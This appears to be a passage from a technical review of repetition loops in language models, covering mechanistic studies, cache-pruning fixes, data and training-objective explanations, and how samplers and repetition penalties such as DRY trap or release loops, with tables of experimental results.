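E4B provides the strongest evidence that specific neurons matter, since editing three of its 430,080 neurons made a large difference and editing random neurons had less effect. But all the loops came from reworded versions of the prompts used to choose the edit, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

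Other findings are evidence against a fixed loop circuit. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they appeared to support or oppose a loop's next token. Rankings from different loops on the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. In E2B, editing did not work best in the layers where the signal for the loop's token was strongest. When the researchers zeroed the three neurons in one layer that most supported loops, four loops remained, so other neurons could evidently sustain them.

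Stopping the repetition also didn't always solve the underlying problem. When allowed longer outputs, the edited 26B and 31B models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of looping verbatim. In one output, the 31B model generated thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, including the sentence "I am looping". An edit to Qwen3.5-4B removed detected repetition from 111 outputs, but 54 of them still ran to the length limit. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the larger Gemma models lacked the facts they needed, which changing the copying mechanism could not supply.

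### Removing the copies

Researchers can also stop the network from attending to the repeated copies without changing the network itself. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Attention heads can use only the tokens in the cache, so deleting an entry hides that token from later steps.

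LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a long run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated tail from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent text from outside the loop. Generation then continues with the same model.

The paper tested this on two small models with prompts designed to cause loops, such as a request to extract names from news articles into a strict data format. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 2,500 tokens.

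| Model and task | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, data extraction | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, data extraction | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, repeated self-revision | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, repeated self-revision | 94.7% | 2.3% |

This is good evidence that visible copies sustain a loop, because the weights and the decoding rule stayed the same. Pruning the cache constantly still left a loop rate of 79.8%, so the benefit did not come from shortening the context alone. A stricter control would have deleted the same number of other tokens at the same moments. The loop rates also count only outputs that ran almost to the 2,500-token limit, so they exclude texts that looped for a while and then recovered.

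LoopGuard intervened an average of 4.8 times per output. Deleting the copies usually ended one loop, but the model often entered another, presumably because the cause of the first repetition was still there.

The *LoopGuard* paper also argues that the cache itself strengthens loops. This is plausible for methods that save memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention, since in a loop those tend to be the repeated ones. One such method raised Qwen3-1.7B's loop rate on the self-revision task from 93.5% to 99.8%. But a full cache doesn't change which tokens are probable, because it stores the same values that the model would otherwise compute again.

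### When a model stops repeating

Repetition doesn't always reinforce itself. When a user asks them to repeat one word over and over, some models comply for a while, then stop and write unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way a model recognises the beginning of a text.

In many models, the first token receives a large share of the attention in later layers, whatever the token is. Researchers call this an *attention sink*, and it seems to help keep text fluent. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer marks the first token, and that one or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values at that position. Those values attract attention in later layers.

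In Llama 2, the first layer identifies the opening token by the absence of any different token to attend to. It responds in nearly the same way to a long run of one word, because the few tokens before the run lose influence as the run grows. The network therefore processes each repeated word as if it began a new text, and its normal processing breaks down. When Yona and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons, the abnormal values shrank. With a small correction to the same mechanism, the model kept repeating the word in their examples, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. The effect doesn't occur with every word, and the details of the first layer are specific to Llama 2.

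On this account, a model repeating a sentence should not escape the loop in the same way, because the sentence keeps supplying the first layer with different tokens. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 1 stopped repeating a single word and began an essay on the United States in the nineteenth century, then got stuck repeating two of the essay's sentences.

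## Whether loops come from the data, the training objective or the network

Copying explains how a loop continues, but not why models trained on text that rarely loops generate loops themselves. Researchers have blamed the structure of language, repetition in the training data, the training objective and the network itself. Proponents of each explanation can cite a change that reduces repetition, but this doesn't establish the cause, because a remedy can work without addressing what originally caused the problem.

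### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute repetition to language itself. They simplify a language model to a *Markov model*, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. Many words lead to the same few words, as "involved" and "interested" both tend to lead to "in". A word's *inflow* is the sum of all words' probabilities of leading to it. A text keeps returning to a high-inflow word, and each time it may continue with the same words as before.

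The table gives invented probabilities for a language with three words.

| Current word | Next is "cats" | Next is "dogs" | Next is "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dogs | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| and | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inflow | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

After "and", the chance that the next four words are "cats and cats and" or "dogs and dogs and" is (0.6 × 0.9)² + (0.4 × 0.9)², or about 42%. If each word led to the other two with equal probability, every word's inflow would be 1 and the chance would be 12.5%.

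Fu and colleagues measure this tendency with a quantity they call the average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\text{tr}(B^{2k})}{d^{\,k}}$$

Here B is the table of probabilities and d is the average number of words that can follow a word. The trace, tr, adds up each word's chance of recurring exactly 2k steps later. R is 1.69 for the table above and 1.29 for the even version, so despite its name it isn't a probability. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, R has an upper limit that rises with inflow, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher R.

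They also tested merging word pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens as a remedy. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated n-grams fell to 0.156, compared with 0.195 for top-p sampling. Human raters gave the two methods nearly the same scores for repetition, 3.40 and 3.38. In one printed sample, the model with merged tokens wrote four times that a battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom, changing only the month.

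The harder problem is applying results about a Markov model to a transformer. Under greedy decoding, a Markov model always loops unless it ends the text, whatever the inflows, because each word has only one successor and the vocabulary is finite. A transformer sees the whole context and can continue differently when a word recurs. Fu and colleagues extend their analysis to transformers by assuming that the model's probabilities at each step differ from a fixed table by small random amounts that average zero. The self-reinforcement measurements contradict this assumption, since repeated copies shift the probabilities steadily in one direction.

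### Repetition in the training text

People repeat words for good reasons, and a model learns to predict a repeated word from its earlier appearances. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues argue that the model then relies on this too heavily when it generates text.

Researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, the share of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. They then divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a new GPT-2 on each part. Within each dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Models from different datasets could differ in how much they repeated even when their training text had the same rep-2, so the repetition rate can't be the only factor. Sorting the texts by repetition may also have sorted them by subject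 and style.

For a more controlled test, Li and colleagues invented *repetition dropout*. When a two-token phrase occurred more than once in a training text, they hid all its occurrences from the attention heads with probability 0.6, choosing separately for each layer and only during training. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of random tokens hidden. The table shows rep-2 for greedy continuations of 128 tokens.

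| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The repetition dropout result is the best evidence for the data account, but it doesn't rule out the network as the cause. Repetition dropout leaves the training text unchanged and makes copying from earlier text less useful, so we would expect the same result if copying circuits in the network caused loops.

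The treatment also made real text harder to predict, raising perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, while random dropout raised it to 23.5. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs to see how repetition helps the model. About half were grammatical, such as pairs containing "the", and about a quarter concerned the text's subject. Hiding the earlier appearance noticeably lowered the probability of the subject words but hardly affected the others. So the model mostly relies on earlier text for words it could not easily predict from grammar, such as the name of the species an article is about.

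Li and colleagues go further and claim that the rival explanations reduce to theirs. They tested this for inflow on Wikipedia. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31% of the training words and lowered rep-2 from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a text affected 8% of the words and gave nearly the same rep-2, 43.6%. Merging an equally large random set of high-inflow pairs raised rep-2 to 52.4%.

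The evidence that the training objective causes loops is weaker. Li and colleagues used ScaleGrad, a training method that discourages words already in the context. It lowered rep-2 to 12.5% when applied to all such words and to 17.5% when applied only to repeated ones. But applying it to a random selection of the same size still lowered rep-2 to 23.0%, about four-fifths of the improvement from targeting repeats. Much of ScaleGrad's effect must therefore come from something other than the repeated words.

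They also call self-reinforcement a by-product of learning from repetition. Their evidence is that subject words become more probable on their second appearance, and that sample texts from models trained with repetition dropout don't fall into endless loops. They did not measure how the probabilities change over many repetitions in those models, which would have been a more direct test.

### What the training objective rewards

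Welleck and colleagues, who proposed unlikelihood training, blame loops on the standard objective of giving high probability to the next token of real text. They argue that this objective scores the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, though greedy decoding uses only that token. They also argue that it scores one token at a time, so it never penalizes a bad sequence that the model generates.

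Suppose the correct next word has a probability of 0.40 and a word already in the text has 0.42. The training loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities would lower the loss only to 0.87, but greedy decoding would then pick the correct word instead of the repeated one.

Welleck and colleagues found too much repetition even when the model predicted each next token from real text, so that none of its own earlier mistakes were in the context. Its top prediction was among the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because even a perfect model's top predictions could repeat more than people do, as with the biased coin.

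Stronger evidence comes from further training that penalizes repeated phrases in the model's own output. This training cut the share of repeated four-word phrases in greedy text from 44% to 14%, while perplexity barely changed, from 25.6 to 25.4. Two models can therefore do equally well on the standard objective and loop to very different degrees. This shows that the objective allows loops, but not that it causes them. Li and colleagues also used the standard objective when they trained models with repetition dropout, and those models repeated far less. Welleck and colleagues themselves call the objective a primary factor and accept that others may contribute.

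Arora and colleagues support the argument's claim that mistakes accumulate, but *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* reports that the damage does not grow as the model's own text gets longer.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) argues that the standard training objective treats a wrongly repeated token like any other wrong token, and that repeats need a stronger penalty because the model may otherwise generate them later. However, the standard objective already lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to its probability, so it corrects a strongly favoured repeat more than an unlikely word.

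The training objective may also affect what a model learns first. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, found that models trained with this objective learn simple repetitive patterns faster than others. They reduced repetition by penalizing repeats that an early version of the same model wrongly predicted. On this view, the objective makes the model overestimate how likely the repetitive patterns in its data are.

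### A census of 17 models

If data were the whole story, different networks trained on the same text should repeat themselves in similar ways. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models using a very small test. The software gives a model two random tokens and takes the most probable next token. It then drops the older of the two, adds the new one and repeats the process:

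$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \; p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If two newlines lead to another newline, the process produces newlines forever, and newline is a *fixed point*. Vera Zúñiga ran each model from 96 random starts and counted how many reached a fixed point. The table shows seven models trained on the Pile, an open 800-gigabyte collection of text. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent networks, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens.

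| Model | Parameters (millions) | Starts that reached a fixed point | Most common final token | Starts that ended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 | 46% | newline | 45% |
| RWKV | 430 | 1% | "time" | 52% |
| Mamba | 370 | 1% | "first" | 82% |
| Pythia | 160 | 43% | newline | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 | 5% | "side" | 46% |
| RWKV | 169 | 0% | newline | 47% |
| Mamba | 130 | 0% | "The" | 57% |

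Pythia differs from the other models at both sizes. GPT-Neo is also a transformer, so the difference isn't simply between transformers and recurrent networks. The difference also persists across sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and from 125 million to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. In the two larger GPT-Neo models, more than half of the starts ended on a newline, but almost none stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determines which token the process reaches, while something about the trained model determines whether that token repeats.

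In the census, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but frequent words tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the final token stood out for inflow in only one model.

The census has serious limits as evidence about loops:

- It is observational. The families also differ in tokenizer, order of training data and training schedule, so the cause need not be the design of the network. Pythia was also the only Pile-trained family with many fixed points.
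- It uses no prompt. In Vera Zúñiga's companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), putting the same nine-token text in front raised the fixed-point share to nearly 100% in two models and lowered it to nearly zero in four others.
- It shows the model only two tokens. When the companion paper widened the window to 16 tokens, four of six models had no fixed points left.
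- Nobody has linked the results to loops in ordinary generation.

A model can score low in the table and still loop in the test. The number of token pairs is finite, so a deterministic process must eventually return to an earlier pair and cycle from there. The census counts only cycles of one repeated token, whereas loops in ordinary text are often a sentence long.

Experiments that change the network's activations are better evidence that parts of the network sustain loops. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes features that become more active when Qwen models repeat themselves endlessly. Amplifying these features increased repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. Harmless repetition depended on the same features, although the researchers had expected it to depend on different ones. These results show what the network does in a loop, but training on ordinary text could have produced those features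 in any network.

### How the data shapes copying

The data and network explanations both involve induction heads, the attention heads that help a model copy from earlier text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested which kinds of text produce them. They trained 60 small transformers on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared in the same context (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability).

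Induction heads formed only when the frequency and reliability of repetition were high enough together. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. In a separate test on real web text, models trained on samples with fewer repeated word pairs developed weaker induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues used small models and did not test whether the models looped.

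Repeating whole documents during training, by contrast, can make a model worse at copying. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained models mostly on text that appeared once, plus a small set of documents repeated many times. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, the most damaging repeat count made some models as bad at copying as models a third of their size. General prediction suffered much less, by the equivalent of losing at most 15% of the parameters. Induction heads also weakened.

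The damage was greatest at moderate repeat counts. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't memorize a large set it sees only a few times, and needs little capacity to memorize a tiny set it sees thousands of times. In between, memorizing is possible but takes up capacity the model could use for other things. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found the same peak in damage in newer models and reproduced it in a simple linear regression, so the peak need not depend on attention.

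Repetition in the data can strengthen or weaken copying, depending on what is repeated. Repeated phrases within a document help to build induction heads, while repeated documents can damage them. In the worst-affected small models that Hernandez and colleagues tested, extra copies of a paragraph no longer made the next copy easier to predict. Such a model might loop less, though the researchers did not check.

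The accounts could therefore describe stages of one process. People reuse words within a text, the training objective rewards a model for predicting those repeats, and the network develops copying circuits to do so. During generation, those circuits make each copy of a sentence more likely to lead to another. This combined account is more plausible than any single-cause account, although the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied suggest something other than copying starts the process.

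### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied the data, the objective and the network independently. A better experiment would train several network designs from scratch, once on each of two versions of a corpus, one ordinary and one in which editors had reworded many repeated phrases. The tokenizer, document order and amount of training would stay the same. Changing the text itself would avoid the main weakness of repetition dropout, which is that it changes what the network can attend to.

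The researchers would train half of the models with the standard objective and the rest with one that rewards ranking the correct token first. This second objective would not penalize repetition directly, because doing so would probably reduce loops whatever their cause. The researchers would then measure loops in ordinary generation, using the same prompts and decoding settings for every model.

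If the data matters most, the edited corpus should reduce looping in every design. A large difference between designs trained on the same corpus would suggest that the network matters most, and a large difference between objectives would support Welleck and colleagues' argument. To test the idea of stages, the researchers could weaken the induction heads in the finished models, and weaken random heads as a control. If the difference in looping between the two corpora then disappeared, repetition in the data would probably be causing loops through copying. If the difference remained, repetition in the data must also cause loops in some other way.

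## How samplers and penalties trap or release a loop

Decoding settings help determine whether a loop ends. Chen and Wang calculate the chance that a loop already under way will continue. They can calculate this exactly because the context of an unbroken loop is predictable, consisting of the opening, some number of complete copies and the beginning of the next one. They can therefore use the token probabilities behind their reinforcement curves to work out what any sampler would do.

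Let Qⱼ be the probability that the model completes another copy when the context already contains j copies. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in that copy, after the sampler's adjustments. Starting from k copies, the probability that the loop lasts for at least m more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \dots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

If every Q is 0.99, the loop has a 37% chance of lasting another 100 copies, and the expected number of further copies is 0.99/0.01, or 99. If every Q is 0.999, the expected number is 999. After 200 copies, the median chance that plain sampling would leave the loop during the next copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

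### When truncation removes the way out

Plain sampling always leaves a way out of a loop, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Truncation can remove that way out. Suppose top-p is set to 0.9. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.89 and the runner-up has 0.05, the sampler keeps both, and the loop has about a 5% chance of breaking at that step. If the loop's token has a probability of 0.9, it reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler discards every other token and the loop is certain to continue at that step.

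A sampler locks a position in a loop when it leaves the loop's next token as the only one that can be chosen. Min-p with a ratio of 0.1 does this when that token is more than ten times as probable as any other, and greedy decoding does it whenever that token ranks first. If every position in the loop stays locked, random sampling cannot end the loop.

A low temperature makes a position more likely to lock if the software applies it before truncation. With a temperature of 0.7 applied first, top-p at 0.9 locks in any token whose original probability is at least 0.823. llama.cpp truncates first by default, so the temperature doesn't affect whether a position locks.

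Chen and Wang tested this on 150 repeated texts per model, mostly single sentences, with up to 200 copies of each. Between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were still locked over the last ten copies with top-p at 0.9, compared with none under plain sampling.

A loop can also reach the token limit when the sampler leaves some chance of escape, because that chance can be too small to make much difference within the limit. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured outputs each, at a temperature of 0.6 and without truncation. Qwen3-4B looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 40, compared with 59 and 54 at their recommended settings. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

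### Dividing the scores of repeated tokens

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version. For a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", their model gave Canberra the highest probability, but sampling sometimes picked Melbourne or Sydney. Greedy decoding avoids that mistake but tends to loop, so they used it and divided each previously generated token's logit by a number θ, with good results at about 1.2.

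Division backfires when a logit is negative. Dividing −4 by 1.2 gives −3.3, which makes the token more probable. Most software now multiplies negative logits instead:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

This version has a less obvious flaw, which Hollows (2026) examines in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. The size of the penalty depends on where zero falls among the logits. Training does not determine this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In this invented example, θ is 1.3 and the loop's token competes with a token that has not appeared before.

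| Constant added | Loop token's logit | New token's logit | Loop token after the penalty | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | Loop token |
| +10 | 16 | 14 | 12.3 | New token |
| −10 | −4 | −6 | −5.2 | Loop token |

All three rows use the same model and the same original probabilities, but the penalty breaks the loop in only one. Hollows ran five models twice with θ at 1.3, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs. That range overstates how often the constant changed a choice, because two texts stay different once they diverge. But on four of the models, the first difference typically came within ten tokens.

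Real models also differ in where their logits fall relative to zero. Among already-seen tokens, 17% had positive logits in GPT-2 and 95% did in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same θ can be a mild penalty on one model and a harsh one on another.

The penalty is especially damaging to structured output, where the same brackets, commas and quotation marks have to recur. With θ at 1.3, a closing bracket with a logit of 20 loses 4.6 points, enough to put it behind an unseen token that was originally a hundred times less probable. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON objects in 200 real formats. Without a penalty, 97% of the results were valid, compared with 95.5% with θ at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Most of the valid results at 1.3 came from formats with no required fields, so they needed little punctuation.

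Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities removes the dependence on zero. In effect, it replaces each seen token's probability p with p to the power θ. JSON validity at θ = 1.3 returned to 97% with this version, but partly because the penalty is much weaker at the same setting. It barely affects a loop whose next token is highly probable. If that token has a probability of 0.99 and the best alternative has 0.005, θ must exceed 527 before greedy decoding switches. When Hollows adjusted the two versions to suppress repetition equally, neither gave clearly better text.

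### Subtracting from the scores instead

Subtraction also avoids the problem, because a fixed subtraction has the same effect wherever zero falls. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives a formula that combines two such penalties:

$$z' = z - \alpha_{\text{frequency}}\, c - \alpha_{\text{presence}}\,[c > 0]$$

Here c is the number of times the token has already appeared, and the bracket equals 1 if it has appeared at all. The *presence penalty* is therefore a single deduction, while the *frequency penalty* grows with each appearance. OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that values as high as 2 can noticeably reduce quality.

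*LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a penalty based on data compression, reports that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding. Some large open models are still run with one. For example, Doubleword, a company that serves open models, uses a presence penalty of 1.5 by default for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. It repeats the Qwen team's warning that high values can occasionally make the model mix languages, perhaps because a foreign word for the same thing carries no penalty.

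### Why a fixed penalty can leave a loop locked

Subtracting d from a token's logit divides its odds against unpenalized tokens by eᵈ. A lock under top-p at 0.9 requires odds of 9 to 1, so with a penalty of 1, the odds before the penalty must be at least about 24.5 to 1, a probability of 0.961. The required probability rises to 0.985 for a penalty of 2 and 0.9945 for a penalty of 3. If the competing tokens are also penalized, the lock can occur at a lower probability.

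A capped penalty therefore only raises the probability at which a position locks, and self-reinforcement often pushes the repeated token's probability past that new threshold. After 200 copies, the median token probability in Chen and Wang's eleven models was at least 0.997.

A penalty that keeps growing is certain to end the loop, as long as the total probability of unseen tokens stays above some fixed minimum. Suppose that minimum is 0.001. Unseen tokens carry no penalty, so the lock must open once the penalty has cut the loop token's weight below nine times that amount. This takes a penalty of about 4.7, which a frequency penalty of 0.5 reaches after ten copies if the token appears once in each. As the penalty grows further, the chance of completing another copy falls towards zero. The loop might not end if the probability of the unseen tokens shrank as fast as the penalty grew.

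The guarantee also depends on how many recent tokens the software counts. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64. In a 20-token loop, a token that occurs once per copy can then appear at most four times in the window, so even a frequency penalty soon stops growing. If the loop is longer than 64 tokens, each such token leaves the window before the loop repeats it, so it gets no penalty.

Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, studied a reasoning model that looped after losing three quarters of its experts. A presence penalty of 1.5 over the last 20,480 tokens cut the number of coding problems that ended in a loop at the token limit from 44 to 25 out of 120. Zhu, Hao and Wang, in *Penalty Decoding*, instead use a shorter window, ignoring distant tokens because this makes a suitable penalty easier to choose. They also correct for length because excessive penalties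 made sentences too short.

The next table shows how many of the repeated texts were still locked at the end of Chen and Wang's test, with top-p at 0.9. The ranges leave out one of the eleven models, Gemma-2-2B, which was much easier to unlock.

| Penalty | Texts still locked |
|---|---|
| None | 88–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 77–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% |
| Mild multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 31–99% |
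| Strong multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 0–35% |
| Frequency, whole context | 0% |

The whole-context frequency penalty released every locked loop, but it also penalizes commas and words such as "the" more and more as a text grows. In structured outputs by Llama-3.1-8B, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7, but it also cut the share of requested items that the model produced from 66% to 43%.

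### Penalizing repeated phrases

A more selective method penalizes a token only when it would continue a phrase that has already appeared. The strictest form, *n-gram blocking*, sets a token's probability to zero if it would complete a repeated phrase of *n* tokens. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) blocks repeated three-token phrases because human summaries in two news collections almost never contain the same one twice. This prevents most loops, but it would also stop a model from writing "New York City" a second time.

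DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a gentler method that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann introduced in 2024. The software looks for earlier passages that match the end of the current text and penalizes the token that came next. If the longest match before a candidate token has n tokens, and n is at least 2, the default settings give

$$z' = z - 0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and has now reached "the cat sat on the" again. Counting each word as a token, the match is five tokens long, so the penalty lowers the score of "mat" by 4.3 points. A ten-token match would lower the next token's score by about 70 points.

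Lists and dialogues have to repeat their formatting, so DRY treats newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as *sequence breakers*. It never penalizes a breaker, and a match can't extend back past one.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY in *Don't Repeat Yourself* by measuring how often a token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this share was 12.4% without a penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY, a 47% reduction from no penalty. Penalizing random tokens just as often lowered the share only to 12.1%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

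They also tested a compressed version of Llama-3-70B on GSM8K mathematics problems, on MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Tokens extending a repeat | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Four-token blocking | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
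| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

In a blind comparison of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, raters judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops 48% of the time and worse 7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 by 64% to 8%.

These results are less informative about locks. The repetition measure counts the same event that DRY penalizes. The main tests also sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so no position could have locked, and limited outputs to 256 tokens, so no long loop could have developed.

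### Loops that DRY cannot end

DRY's breakers protect some loops as well as formatting. Matching restarts after every breaker, so the penalty is limited by the longest run of tokens without one. If that run has g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1, however many copies of the loop the context contains. With a run of six, the penalty can't exceed 4.3, and the loop continues if each of its tokens has a probability of about 0.9985 or more. With a run of eight, the limit is 13.1, which is usually enough to end the loop.

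Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences. Of the texts that got stuck in a loop under top-p alone, 61% stayed stuck under DRY when the colons were six tokens apart, and 0.2% when they were eight apart. When they inserted semicolons, which DRY doesn't treat as sequence breakers, DRY ended every loop.

JSON records, short lines and quoted dialogue often have breakers every few tokens. The researchers found 199 loops in text that six models generated with DRY switched on, and none had a run of more than seven tokens without a breaker. DRY may have pushed some outputs into such loops. In the four runs where they examined this, the number of loops whose longest run was five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83.

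Removing the breakers eliminated loops from the structured outputs but reduced the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% on Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% on Llama-3.1-8B, though each figure comes from only 45 outputs. Weidmann and colleagues found the same problem with tables and dialogue. DRY penalized a format-required token at 28.4% of steps without breakers, compared with 1.2% with them.

Chen and Wang instead add a second penalty based on the number of copies. Their software counts how many times a candidate token has already followed the same 24 tokens, including any breakers. If this count c is at least 2, the penalty is

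$$0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

The count penalty is 0.8 at a count of two, 7.2 at four and 65 at six. *DRY-C* applies the larger of this penalty and DRY's own. The researchers also tried the count penalty alone. They compared the methods on 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

| Method | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
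| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

The remaining loops under DRY-C were short, with a median of five or six copies on the two models for which Chen and Wang report it. Some loops turned into near-repetition. The share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that had no verbatim loop but had mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% under DRY to 12.2% under DRY-C. The share with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

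### What the penalties cost

Mathematical reasoning constantly reuses expressions, and DRY starts to penalize a repeat after two matching tokens. Chen and Wang measured DRY's effect on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder problem set.

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | With DRY-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
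| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. In many others, it failed to finish within the token limit. With the count penalty alone, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its level under the recommended settings on all four tests, so DRY's penalty on matching phrases must cause the loss of accuracy.

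Weidmann and colleagues conclude from their results on Llama-3-70B that DRY is safe to leave on by default, but Chen and Wang show that this doesn't hold for smaller models or harder problems. The studies also differ in how far back DRY looks, 1,024 tokens in the first and 4,096 in the second. When Chen and Wang reduced the distance to 1,024, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its normal score.

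Strong multiplicative penalties can damage program code too. Lazaridis and colleagues set θ to 1.3 for Gemma 4 E4B and asked for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the model ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. It replaced the command `writeln!` with an invented one, `writable!`, after the penalty lowered the score of the correct name. The standard refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". At θ = 1.15 the code was unaffected, and Gemma 4 31B wrote good Rust code even at 1.3.

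Mild penalties can improve structured output when the model would otherwise loop. In Chen and Wang's tests on Qwen3-4B, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens raised the share of valid JSON from 27% to 51% and the share of requested items from 34% to 53%. With the penalty, 22 loops still reached the limit.

Every method has trouble when the user wants repetition. Chen and Wang gave models tasks such as copying a sentence eight times or writing a chorus after each verse. Switching on DRY cut success from 91% to 12% on Qwen and from 95% to 10% on Llama, and DRY-C did no better. In a stricter version with 160 attempts per model, Qwen succeeded 126 times at its recommended settings, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count penalty alone. When a task required the same long note in every record, the models added extra spaces to the later copies, which avoided the penalty by breaking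 the match but made the copies wrong.

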